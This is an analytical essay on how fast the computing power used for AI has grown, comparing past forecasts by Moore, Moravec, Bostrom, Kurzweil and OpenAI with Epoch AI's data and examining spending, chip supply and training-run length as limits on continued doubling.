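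Most of the additional transistors went into chips that do many calculations at once. This barely speeds up a program whose steps must run one after another, but it does speed up neural networks, whose calculations are easy to divide. A forecast of processor speed based on Moore's law would have been far too high after 2005, but a forecast of total operations per second could still have been accurate.

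### Dating computers as powerful as the brain

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated how many operations per second the brain performs and then projected when computers would match it. According to his *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), his estimate rose from a trillion (10^12) operations per second in the early 1970s to ten trillion in the 1980s and 100 trillion in the 1990s.

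In an early essay, *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec estimated that the brain was a million times more powerful than existing computers and argued that ten years could be enough to close the gap. Doing so through hardware progress alone would have required computing power to double every six months, but his chart showed the cost of a transistor falling 100-fold per decade, which is a halving every 18 months. He was counting on extra spending to make up the difference, through a project on the scale of the Apollo programme that would connect a million microprocessors, but nobody funded such a project.

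Moravec's 1988 book *Mind Children* projected that a $10 million supercomputer would reach ten trillion operations per second before 2010, and that a $1,000 personal computer would match it by 2030. A 10,000-fold fall in price over twenty years implies that computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. Both milestones came early. Moravec reports that Virginia Tech reached ten trillion operations per second in 2004 by connecting 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million. In 2020 Sony began selling a $500 games console with about the same nominal speed. The implied doubling time is about 15 months, although this comparison overstates the console's relative speed, because its figure is a theoretical maximum at lower numerical precision.

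Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, estimates that matching the brain takes about 100 trillion instructions per second. He starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, which detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. He then multiplies by 100,000, because the brain is about that many times larger than the retina.

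Moravec wrote that the doubling time of computer performance had shortened from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s, and he expected cheap machines to match the brain in the 2020s. The projected date depends on which doubling time continues. AI and robotics programs had about 500 million instructions per second available in 1998, which was 17.6 doublings short of the roughly 100 trillion needed to match the brain. That gap would close in 2015 at 12 months per doubling, in 2024 at 18 months and in 2033 at 24 months. The hardware forecast was about right. In 2025 Nvidia released a graphics card for about $2,000 that performs roughly 100 trillion operations per second at standard precision, and cheaper cards reach that speed at the lower precision common in AI.

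The article also mocks engineers who had predicted the end of progress in chips, first in the mid-1970s and again in 1996, when press reports said progress would last perhaps another decade. Transistor counts kept growing long after both predictions, but the 1996 forecast was accurate for clock speed.

Moravec argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get access to better hardware. The economist Robin Hanson, in commentary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998), asked whether, if so, it would make sense to give a few researchers supercomputers and fire the rest. His question exposes a gap in the argument, because a hardware trend does not measure how much of the progress depends on people having ideas.

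### Bostrom and Kurzweil

In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom works out how the date when computers match the brain's processing power depends on the doubling time. He took Moravec's 10^14 operations per second as a lower estimate for the brain. For an upper estimate, he multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 connections each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal, and gave the result as 10^17. The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second.

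| Brain estimate | Date with 12-month doubling | Date with 18-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10^14 operations per second | 2004 | 2008 |
| 10^17 operations per second | 2015 | 2024 |

Bostrom's four numbers multiply to 2.5 × 10^17, and the dates in the lower row match that product better than they match the rounded figure. The rounding hardly matters because, as Bostrom points out, even a tenfold increase in the upper estimate would delay the date by only three to five years.

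Supercomputers reached both levels within the predicted ranges. Bostrom reports in an October 2005 postscript that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10^14 operations per second. Another IBM machine, Summit, passed 10^17 in 2018. From 1997 to 2018, the speed of the leading supercomputer doubled about every 15 months, midway between the two assumed doubling times.

On software, Bostrom guessed that neuroscientists would understand the brain's basic principles well enough by about 2012 for programmers to copy them. In the 2005 postscript, he noted that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI, although hardware had passed his lower estimate. In a 2008 postscript, he put the probability of superintelligence by 2033 below 50 percent. He also doubted that backpropagation, a method of adjusting a neural network's weights to reduce its errors, would work well for large networks, but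 developers now use it to train the largest ones.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made bolder predictions. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) estimates the brain's capacity at 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second. Kurzweil started from the two billion calculations per second that $2,000 bought in 1997. If that figure doubled every 12 months, it would reach the brain's capacity by 2020, after 23 doublings. If it doubled every 18 months, the date would be 2032.

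In 2020 a $700 graphics card could perform about 30 trillion operations per second at standard precision, or about 120 trillion at reduced precision. Three of these cards, for roughly the $2,000 in Kurzweil's forecast, would still have been more than 50 times too slow to meet it. The actual doubling time was about 16 to 18 months.

*The Singularity Is Near* (2005) lowers the brain estimate slightly, to 10^16, and argues that the doubling time is getting shorter. It predicts that a machine will pass the Turing test, a test of whether people can tell a computer from a human in conversation, by 2029. It also predicts that by 2045 machines will add a billion times as much intelligence in a single year as all humans had in 2005. Those dates are still in the future, but Epoch AI's recent figure of 1.7 years for price-performance gives no sign that the doubling time is shortening.

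### OpenAI's "AI and compute"

Moravec, Bostrom and Kurzweil projected the power of computers. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) instead measured how much computation developers had used to train well-known AI systems. Where possible, the researchers counted the operations directly. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their maximum speed. For AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition system trained on two graphics chips, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 floating-point operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP.

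AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind presented in October 2017, used about 1,800 petaflop/s-days, according to iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law*. That is about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 300,000 times as much as AlexNet used. This increase equals 18.2 doublings over the five years between the two systems, or one every 3.4 months.

If OpenAI's trend of doubling every 3.4 months had continued, training compute would have doubled 27 times in the 92 months from AlphaGo Zero to June 2025, growing about 140 million-fold. The largest training run would have used 2.2 × 10^31 FLOP, about 44,000 times more than the largest one known at the time, which used about 5 × 10^26. The actual increase was about 3,200-fold, which corresponds to a doubling time of 7.9 months. The size of the overshoot also depends on rounding. OpenAI described its trend as roughly tenfold growth a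 year too, although a 3.4-month doubling time implies 11.5-fold growth, and using ten reduces the overshoot to about 15,000 times.

OpenAI never made a forecast for 2025. Its post said that the trend could continue for "several more years", and warned that past trends could not show how long it would last. But the post underestimated how soon cost would become a limit. It estimated that the largest training runs used hardware worth a few million dollars, and concluded that absolute limits were far away because the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. If price-performance doubles every two years and training compute every 3.4 months, the hardware cost doubles every four months. Starting from $5 million, it would reach a trillion dollars in less than six years, and about $50 trillion by June 2025.

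Critics soon raised the problem of cost. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, found that experiments would soon become unaffordable if they kept growing so fast. *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar conclusion for the end of the 2020s, even if computing power per dollar doubled every two years. Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, observed that the same data could be a reason to expect slower progress if the advances of the 2010s depended on growth in spending that could not last.

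OpenAI itself attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, though custom chips had also helped. Between 2012 and 2014, most of the systems in the data used one to eight graphics chips. Going from a few chips to hundreds or thousands was comparatively cheap, but each further doubling cost more.

Growth in training computation fell below OpenAI's trend almost as soon as OpenAI published it. Lyzhov (2021), in *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, found less than one doubling in the computation used for the largest training runs between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten between 2015 and 2018. Returning to the trend would have required an experiment with about 100 times the computation of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model, at a cost of $200 million to $1.5 billion.

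This finding depended on uncertain estimates. An earlier calculation for AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for the video game StarCraft II, had given 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would have roughly continued the trend. Lyzhov's figure was 2 × 10^23, and a reader's correction lowered it to 6 × 10^22, one-fortieth of the earlier estimate.

### How later researchers arrived at six months

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected 123 systems, compared with OpenAI's 15. They divided the history into three trends:

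- From 1952 to 2010, training compute doubled every 21.3 months.
- From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months for most systems, with an interval of 4.3 to 9 months.
- From late 2015 to 2022, a separate group of very large systems, beginning with AlphaGo, doubled every 9.9 months, with an interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months.

When Sevilla and colleagues limited their data to the years from AlexNet to the end of 2017, they got a doubling time of 3.7 months, which supports OpenAI's measurement for that period. Including later data changed the result. Growth may have slowed after 2017, but Sevilla and colleagues prefer the explanation that big companies began a separate series of much larger training runs around 2015, and that OpenAI had fitted a single trend to both groups. They acknowledge that they sorted the systems partly by intuition and are not confident in the distinction.

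The AlphaGo systems strongly affect the slope because they were so far above everything else at the time. In 2018 they were at the end of the data and made the line steeper. By 2022 they were near the beginning of the large-scale group and made its line flatter.

The next table starts from AlphaGo Zero and applies each proposed doubling time up to June 2025.

| Doubling time | Source | Projected training compute | Compared with 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
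|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 months | OpenAI | 2.2 × 10^31 | 44,000 times too high |
| 5.7 months | Sevilla and colleagues, most systems | 1.1 × 10^28 | 22 times too high |
| 9.9 months | Sevilla and colleagues, very large systems | 9.8 × 10^25 | 5 times too low |
| 24 months | Moore's law | 2.2 × 10^24 | 225 times too low |

The 5.7-month projection is too high partly because AlphaGo Zero was an unusually large starting point. Larger datasets have since confirmed a doubling time of about six months for leading systems. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* estimates growth of four to five times a year, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives 4.1 times a year since 2010, or a doubling every 5.9 months.

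The evidence about the decades before 2010 is less consistent. OpenAI later extended its data back to 1959, found a doubling time of about two years, and concluded that the "AI winters", when funding fell sharply, had little effect. But according to Moravec, AI programs remained stuck at about a million instructions per second between 1960 and 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. Budgets shrank and the number of research groups grew, so researchers bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones. The disagreement probably comes from the choice of systems, since OpenAI selected prominent results and Moravec described what ordinary researchers had.

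### Which doublings lasted

| Forecast | Assumed doubling time | Actual doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Moore, components per chip, 1965–1975 | 12 months | 13 months |
| Moore, components per chip from 1975 | 24 months | 27 months, to 2024 |
| Moravec's *Mind Children*, price of a fixed computing speed | 18 months | about 15 months, 2004–2020 |
| Bostrom, fastest supercomputer from 1997 | 12 or 18 months | 15 months, to 2018 |
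| Kurzweil, computing speed per dollar from 1997 | 12 months | 16 to 18 months, to 2020 |
| OpenAI's trend, extended from 2017 | 3.4 months | 7.9 months, to 2025 |

Computing power per dollar has the longest record of growth. According to Moravec, it rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, through mechanical calculators, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. The doubling time fell from about four years in the first period to about two in the second. Transistor counts have kept close to Moore's revised pace for half a century. Clock speed also grew for decades, but its growth stopped within a few years when Dennard scaling ended.

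The fastest doubling trends lasted the least time. Components per chip doubled yearly for about 16 years, and training compute doubled every 3.4 months for about five. Both trends combined steady technical progress with a gain that could run out. In Moore's case, that gain came from eliminating wasted space on the chip, and in OpenAI's, from inexpensive opportunities to use more chips. Moore separated the limited gain from the steady progress and made a forecast that worked for decades. A forecaster who sees an unusually short doubling time today can do the same by asking how much of the growth comes from sources with a visible limit, such as the share of a company's budget that goes into one training run.

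Forecasts of when hardware would match the brain were mostly good. Moravec's and Bostrom's dates were about right or too late, and only Kurzweil's was clearly too early. But these successes are little evidence of whether enough hardware leads to intelligence. When supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate around 2005, nobody used them to build a humanlike mind. Moravec had expected this, since owners of machines costing tens of millions of dollars had more valuable uses for them. Bostrom treated hardware as only one requirement, so the lack of a breakthrough in 2005 didn't refute his forecast either.

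AI research output has also grown more slowly than hardware. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, find that computing resources doubled about every two years, benchmark measures every 2.5 to 3 years, and papers and patents only every ten years. In their economic model, output is proportional to computing resources raised to the power 0.2, so computing resources have to double five times to double output if the number of researchers stays the same. Douglas and Verstyuk assume that AI's share of all computing is constant, but acknowledge that it has probably grown a lot since 2010.

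The brain forecasts also focused on how fast a computer must be to run a mind, and much less on how much computation it would take to create one, which later mattered most. A computer running at Bostrom's upper estimate of 10^17 operations per second would need about 160 years to complete a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At Moravec's estimate of 10^14, it would need about 160,000 years.

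## How fast the computing power used for AI has grown

OpenAI's 2018 measurement covered 15 systems. Epoch AI now tracks more than 3,200, along with chip sales, data centres and hardware prices, and many forecasters take their doubling times from its data. Its current estimated doubling times range from five to 21 months.

| Quantity | Yearly multiple | Doubling time | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5 (90% interval 4 to 6) | 5.2 months | since 2020 |
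| Capacity to run AI agents | 4.6 | 5.5 months | year to mid-2026 |
| Cost of training | 3.5 | 6.6 months | recent years |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 | 7 months | since August 2024 |
| Installed stock of AI chips | 3.3 | 7 months | since 2022 |
| Computing power of chips sold per quarter | 2.5 | 9 months | since 2024 |
| Price-performance of AI chips | 1.49 | 1.7 years | since 2023 |

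### How Epoch AI makes the estimates

Researchers still estimate the computing power used in undisclosed training runs from chip counts, chip speed and training time, as OpenAI did in 2018. Leaked data cited in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. An A100 performs at most 312 trillion operations a second at the precision common in training. Training GPT-4 therefore took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP if the chips averaged a third of that speed, or about 3 × 10^25 if they averaged half.

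The interval of four- to sixfold growth a year corresponds to doubling times of 4.6 to 6 months. Over ten years, that compounds to between a million-fold and a 60-million-fold increase. Estimates over shorter periods are much less certain. In 2024 Epoch AI found that training compute for notable models of all kinds had grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, with an interval of 3.7 to 4.6. For models released after February 2022, the estimate was 4.4-fold, but the interval ran from 1.5 to 11.8. That interval corresponds to doubling times from 3.4 months, OpenAI's old figure, to about 20 months.

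Epoch AI estimates chip sales from revenue. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue, and its comments to investors indicate how that revenue divides among products. Epoch AI then divides each product's revenue by an estimated price to get the number of chips sold. For the first quarter of 2024, it estimates sales of 551,000 chips for the H100 and the closely related H200 combined, with a 90 percent range of 467,000 to 647,000. If the assumed price is wrong by the same percentage in every quarter, the error changes the estimated number of chips but not the growth rate. The figures for other makers are less reliable. In its data notes, Epoch AI describes one of its estimates for Amazon as "more speculative" and warns readers not to take the intervals for Huawei too literally.

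Epoch AI compares different chips by how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second at its peak. Eight-bit numbers are less precise but take less work to multiply, and big developers now use them for both training and running models. By this measure, one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s. Counting chips alone would miss the growth that comes from faster chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the computing power of those shipments doubled because more of the chips were newer, faster models.

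Epoch AI calculates average price-performance by dividing the combined computing power of all the chips bought in a quarter by the dollars spent on them, in constant 2025 prices. In the last quarter of 2025, compared with Nvidia's H100, Nvidia's GB300 provided 2.3 times as much computing power per dollar and Google's TPU v6e provided 5.9 times as much. But buyers spent about $32 billion on the GB300 and only $1.6 billion on the TPU v6e, so the GB300 affected the average far more. The average can therefore rise without any new technology if buyers move to chips that already offer better value. It also rises in jumps, having hardly changed until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation replaced older chips.

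The series on agents, AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, combines the chip sales data with an index of how well each chip runs models. According to Epoch AI, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. When a model produces text piece by piece, a chip's arithmetic units often sit idle until data arrives, so faster memory and faster links between chips can help more than extra arithmetic. The 4.6-fold growth implies a doubling time of 5.5 months, but one year of data is weak evidence for that rate, because a new chip generation can deliver such a gain once without repeating it every year.

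### A stock and the sales that add to it

The stock of chips at the end of a year is the stock at the start plus the year's sales, minus any chips owners retired. How fast the stock grows depends on how large the year's sales are relative to the starting stock.

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, and that the chips installed that year had, in total, 2.7 times the computing power of those installed in 2024. These figures can be used to calculate the stock at the start of 2024. If the stock at the end of 2024 was 100 units, tripling it took 200 units of new chips in 2025. Installations in 2024 were then 200/2.7, or about 74 units, which leaves 26 units at the start of that year. The rows from 2026 onwards assume that sales grow 2.5-fold a year.

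| Year | Units added | Growth in additions | Stock at year end | Growth in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 74 | | 100 | 3.9-fold |
| 2025 | 200 | 2.7-fold | 300 | 3.0-fold |
| 2026 | 500 | 2.5-fold | 800 | 2.7-fold |
| 2027 | 1,250 | 2.5-fold | 2,050 | 2.6-fold |
| 2028 | 3,125 | 2.5-fold | 5,175 | 2.5-fold |

If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock eventually grows at the same rate, and each year's additions equal 1.5 times the stock at the start of the year. In 2025 additions were twice the opening stock, because sales had surged so quickly that the stock was still small by comparison. The stock kept growing faster than sales while it caught up. Epoch AI measured 2.6-fold growth in computing capacity for the year to mid-2026, which is close to the figures in the table.

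Leaving out retired chips makes little difference at this speed, because chips more than four years old make up less than 3 percent of a stock that grows 2.5-fold a year.

A slowdown in the growth of chip sales shows up late in the total stock of AI computing power. In Epoch AI's data, combined sales of Nvidia and Google chips rose 5.9-fold, from about 117,000 H100 equivalents in the first quarter of 2023 to 693,000 a year later. Year-on-year growth then slowed to 3.4-fold in the second quarter of 2024 and 2.6-fold in the third, yet the stock still grew almost fourfold over 2024.

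The seven-month doubling time for the stock since 2022 averages the surge and the slower growth that followed. Epoch AI earlier estimated that the stock of computing power from Nvidia's chips alone had grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, doubling every ten months. Current sales are a better starting point than either average for forecasting the stock in 2030.

Whether sales growth has slowed further since 2024 is unclear. Epoch AI sees some signs of it, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had not recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Growth in spending has slowed. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing grew 3.4-fold in its 2024 fiscal year and 2.6-fold in the next, according to figures collected by Epoch AI. In the first three quarters of fiscal 2026, which ended in October 2025, average quarterly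 revenue was about 1.4 times that of the year before. The other series imply similar growth for the whole market. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 1.49 times as much each year, spending on chips grows about 1.7-fold a year, doubling every 16 months.

### Where the growth in training compute comes from

The computation in a training run equals the money spent on it multiplied by the computation that a dollar buys. According to Epoch AI, the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year. Multiplying by the 1.49-fold growth in price-performance gives

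3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

which is close to the measured rate of 5. The same calculation in doubling times, with every figure in months, is

1/6.6 + 1/20.9 ≈ 1/5.0

On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for about 76 percent of the growth and better price-performance for 24 percent. The close match is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the price-performance figure starts in 2023 and the training figure in 2020, and because researchers usually estimate a training run's cost from the same chip counts and training times they use to estimate its computation.

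The division between spending and price-performance still matters for long forecasts, because the two have very different prospects. If spending per run stopped rising and price-performance kept improving at its current pace, training compute would double every 21 months. Over ten years it would grow about 54-fold, instead of nearly ten million-fold.

Training compute equals the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each chip and the length of the training run. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, the increase in the number of chips has probably contributed most to the growth in training compute since 2018, but longer training and better hardware have also contributed. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips. By 2025, the largest systems in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* had more than 100,000 chips, cost billions of dollars and used as much electricity as a medium-sized city.

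The computing power of the largest data centre is growing more slowly than the compute used in the largest training run. Epoch AI finds that the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. xAI's Colossus 1 held the record that September with 100,000 H100 equivalents, and Colossus 2 has since raised it to 1.5 million. If training compute really grows fivefold a year, developers would have to make up the remaining factor of about 1.5 a year by training for longer, connecting several sites or giving a larger part of each site to a single model.

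The largest training runs would also have to use a growing share of the world's chips. The annual growth factor for training compute is about twice that for computing power sold, so the share going to the largest run has to roughly double each year. So far there have been plenty of chips. Josh You told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP would take at least 200,000 chips, which is about 1 percent of the 20 million H100 equivalents that existed in May 2026.

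### Whether the training trend has held since 2025

GPT-5, released in the summer of 2025, was the first clear reason to doubt the trend, because OpenAI used less computation to pretrain it than it had used for GPT-4.5. Each previous major GPT release had taken roughly 100 times as much computation as the one before, and another such step would have meant about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining.

Transformer gives two explanations. The first is that chips were scarce. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, by You's estimate, and a run of 10^27 FLOP would have occupied about half of them for three months, while the company also needed them to serve customers and run experiments. The second is that researchers had found that training models to reason gave comparable improvements for a small fraction of the cost. GPT-4.5, a very large model that many people found disappointing, had made further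 pretraining look like a poor use of chips.

The old GPT schedule was also faster than the industry trend. A hundredfold increase every two years requires tenfold growth a year, which You considers unrealistic. Over three years, the same increase requires 4.6-fold growth a year, close to Epoch AI's rate. GPT-5 could therefore have used far less than 10^27 FLOP and still kept to the wider trend, but it used less than GPT-4.5, which put OpenAI's main model below that trend.

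Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, released in mid-2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 24 times the estimate for GPT-4, which was released 28 months earlier. The increase corresponds to growth of 3.9-fold a year, just below the interval for the long-run trend.

The known record has grown more slowly since then. The New York Times figure for GPT-6 Astra, which led the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026, is nearly 10^27 FLOP, about twice Grok 4's total. Fivefold annual growth from Grok 4 would have reached about 3.3 × 10^27 by that month. From GPT-4 to GPT-6 Astra, compute grew about threefold a year, doubling about every seven and a half months.

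OpenAI's pretraining loss is consistent with a pause in scaling followed by a recovery. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that the loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, and began to improve again with GPT-5.3. But better algorithms can lower loss as well as more computation, so the improvement doesn't show that OpenAI returned to its earlier rate of scaling.

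Anthropic has since disclosed figures that look much harder to reconcile with fivefold growth. On 4 December 2026 its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), a reply to OpenAI's post on loss. Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, were trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, as Radar Digital reports in *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said the same day that some were well below that level and that outsiders generally overestimate how much computing power Anthropic uses, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家.

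These models came about a year after Grok 4 and used less than a fifth of its computation. Anthropic had expected to scale up sooner. In early 2025 it told the business professor Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger. Simon Willison reproduces the note on his blog.

A trend through the largest models can continue even when most releases fall far below it. A company might release five models a year, one as large as it can afford and four with a tenth of that model's training compute or less, because many customers want something cheap and fast. If the largest model's training compute grows fivefold every year, the trend continues even though four of every five releases fall below it. Kaplan's statement covers "most" Claude models, so one or two could still be large.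 Epoch AI fits its line to the five largest language models at any time, so the trend could hold without any Claude model among them, as long as other companies kept building bigger ones.

A company's total computing power can grow rapidly even if its training runs are small. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, and OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Much of that capacity goes to experiments and to running models for customers. Transformer cites an estimate that running models accounts for 44 percent of OpenAI's total.

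Anthropic also disclosed that some of the smaller models were among the best in the world, which is a bigger problem for the doubling argument than the rest of the disclosure. McCandlish attributes many recent gains to better algorithms. If the largest training run and the most capable model belong to different companies, even an accurate forecast of the largest run is less useful for predicting how capable the best model will be.

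These comparisons depend on estimates that outsiders can rarely check. AI companies usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons, as McCandlish acknowledged. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data in autumn 2026 and concluded that development was going about twice as fast as a year earlier, but that Anthropic removed the details of what was driving the acceleration from the published report.

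A longer data series makes the fitted growth rate less sensitive to bad estimates. Suppose that models come out evenly over six years, that the fitted growth rate is fivefold a year, and that every estimate from the final year is ten times too high. Correcting those estimates would lower the fitted rate to 3.6-fold a year and lengthen the doubling time from 5.2 to 6.4 months. A forecast that starts from the newest model would also start from a figure ten times too high, which at a 5.2-month doubling time puts every projected date about 17 months too early.

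For the same reason, a real change in growth is slow to show up in a rate fitted to a long series. If training compute had grown fivefold a year for five years and then not at all in the sixth, the fitted rate would still be 4.4-fold a year, within Epoch AI's interval of 4 to 6. The fivefold figure describes the period since 2020 well, but the largest training runs could still have barely grown in the past year.

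## How long computing power can keep doubling

If spending on training runs stopped rising and only price-performance improved, the doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 months to 1.7 years, by Epoch AI's figures. A million-fold increase would then take 35 years instead of less than nine.

Growth over ten years depends heavily on when spending stops rising, because each additional year of increases multiplies the ten-year total by about 3.4.

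| Spending per run stops rising | Growth in training compute over ten years |
|---|---|
| Now | 54-fold |
| After 3 years | 2,000-fold |
| After 5 years | 23,000-fold |
| After 8 years | 870,000-fold |
| Never | 9.8 million-fold |

In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov (2025) wrote that the computing power of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year. At that rate, a system built in 2028 would cost about $140 billion and one built in 2030 would cost $770 billion. Nesov thought nobody would pay the 2030 price unless AI had reached some crucial new capabilities by then. If funding levelled off after 2028, growth would fall to 1.4-fold a year, and repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would take until about 2050.

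In the discussion under the post, Nesov moved the date to 2045 to allow for spending that still rises by about 10 percent a year. Another participant suggested that growth could instead be slower, because chip makers pay for research out of chip sales. If sales stop growing, price-performance may also improve more slowly, and a doubling time of 1.7 years could be too optimistic.

### Money

At its recent pace of 3.5-fold a year, the cost of the largest training runs rises a hundredfold in

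ln 100 / ln 3.5 = 3.7 years

A hundredfold increase in the cost of a single training run is conceivable. A run that costs $1 billion today would then cost $100 billion in 2030. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the hardware for the largest runs will cost about $200 billion by then, although a developer would spread that cost over several models. A second hundredfold increase would raise the cost of one run to $10 trillion in 2034.

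The industry as a whole has less room to grow. Capital spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, which Epoch AI puts at almost 1 percent of world output. A hundredfold increase would bring it to about $100 trillion, roughly four fifths of the $123.6 trillion that the International Monetary Fund projected for the world economy in 2026, according to Voronoi's *The World’s 50 Largest Economies by GDP in 2026*.

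Many financial analysts expect total spending to level off soon. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows spending by the biggest cloud companies (hyperscalers) rising from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026, then staying at $1.1 to $1.2 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. JPMorgan's analysts forecast $1.4 trillion of AI-related spending in 2027 and a plateau in 2028, according to Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Sees $450 Billion AI Debt Blitz in 2027 Before Plateau* (2026). Their total of $7 trillion for 2027 to 2031 averages $1.4 trillion a year, which implies no growth after 2027.

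If these analysts are right, total spending will stop rising in little more than a year. But their forecasts could easily be too low. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the research firm TrendForce has already raised its forecast for 2027 spending growth at nine large cloud companies from 50 percent to 60 percent.

If spending on chips stopped growing, the world's stock of them would still grow, but more slowly. If the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold in 2027 and spending then stays flat, the stock would still grow about 1.9-fold in 2028 and 1.7-fold in 2029, because new chips add to the installed ones and each dollar buys more computing power.

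Financing became harder in the autumn of 2026. According to Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), Moody's expects five hyperscalers and the AI cloud company CoreWeave to invest more than $800 billion in 2026, but they generated only $644 billion in cash after dividends in the twelve months to June. They are borrowing much of the difference. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) calls the financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and adds that AI investment may be pushing up interest rates worldwide, which would make further borrowing more expensive. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports that some private credit funds have become more selective about data-centre deals. Moody's still thinks most hyperscalers can take on more debt.

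### Longer training runs

Developers have also raised training compute by running their chips for longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of 1.3 to 1.5. Longer training runs account for part of the growth in spending, since using the same chips for longer costs more.

Very long runs stop paying because chips and training methods keep improving while the run goes on. Suppose that a developer has fixed a release date and is deciding how early to start. An earlier start gives more training time but locks in older chips and methods. If the combined efficiency of hardware and algorithms grows at a continuous rate g, a run of D years delivers useful computation in proportion to

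D × e^(−gD)

This is largest when D = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year and price-performance 1.35-fold, or about fourfold together. That makes g about 1.4 and the best run length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Faster progress shortens the best run. If algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best run would last less than six months.

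On the current trend, training runs reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If developers did not compensate, growth in training compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year. The doubling time would lengthen from 5.2 to 6.5 months, which would make the ten-year total 29 times smaller. Developers could compensate by using more chips, but this would cost more money.

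The limit is soft. By the same formula, a twelve-month run delivers only 6 percent less useful computation than the best run. But it occupies the chips for 40 percent longer, so a developer would need an unusual reason to choose it.

### The labs' share of the world's chips

An AI company can expand its computing power faster than the world's total grows only by taking a larger share of that total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. In its illustration, two companies start with 20 percent and quadruple their computing power each year, while the world's total triples. Their share grows by a third every year and reaches about 80 percent within five years. After that, their computing power can grow hardly any faster than the world's total.

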